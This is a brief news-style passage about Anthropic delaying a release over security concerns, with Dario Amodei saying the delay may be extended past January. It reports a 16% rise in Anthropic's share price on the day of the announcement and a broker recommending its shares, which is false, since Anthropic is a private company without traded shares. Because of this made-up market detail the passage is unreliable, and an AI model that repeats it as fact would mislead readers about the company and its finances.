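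Anthropic's delay has so far been a limited test of whether a leading company can hold back. Its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though a broker also recommended the shares that day. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. A longer pause would hurt the company more if rivals kept going.
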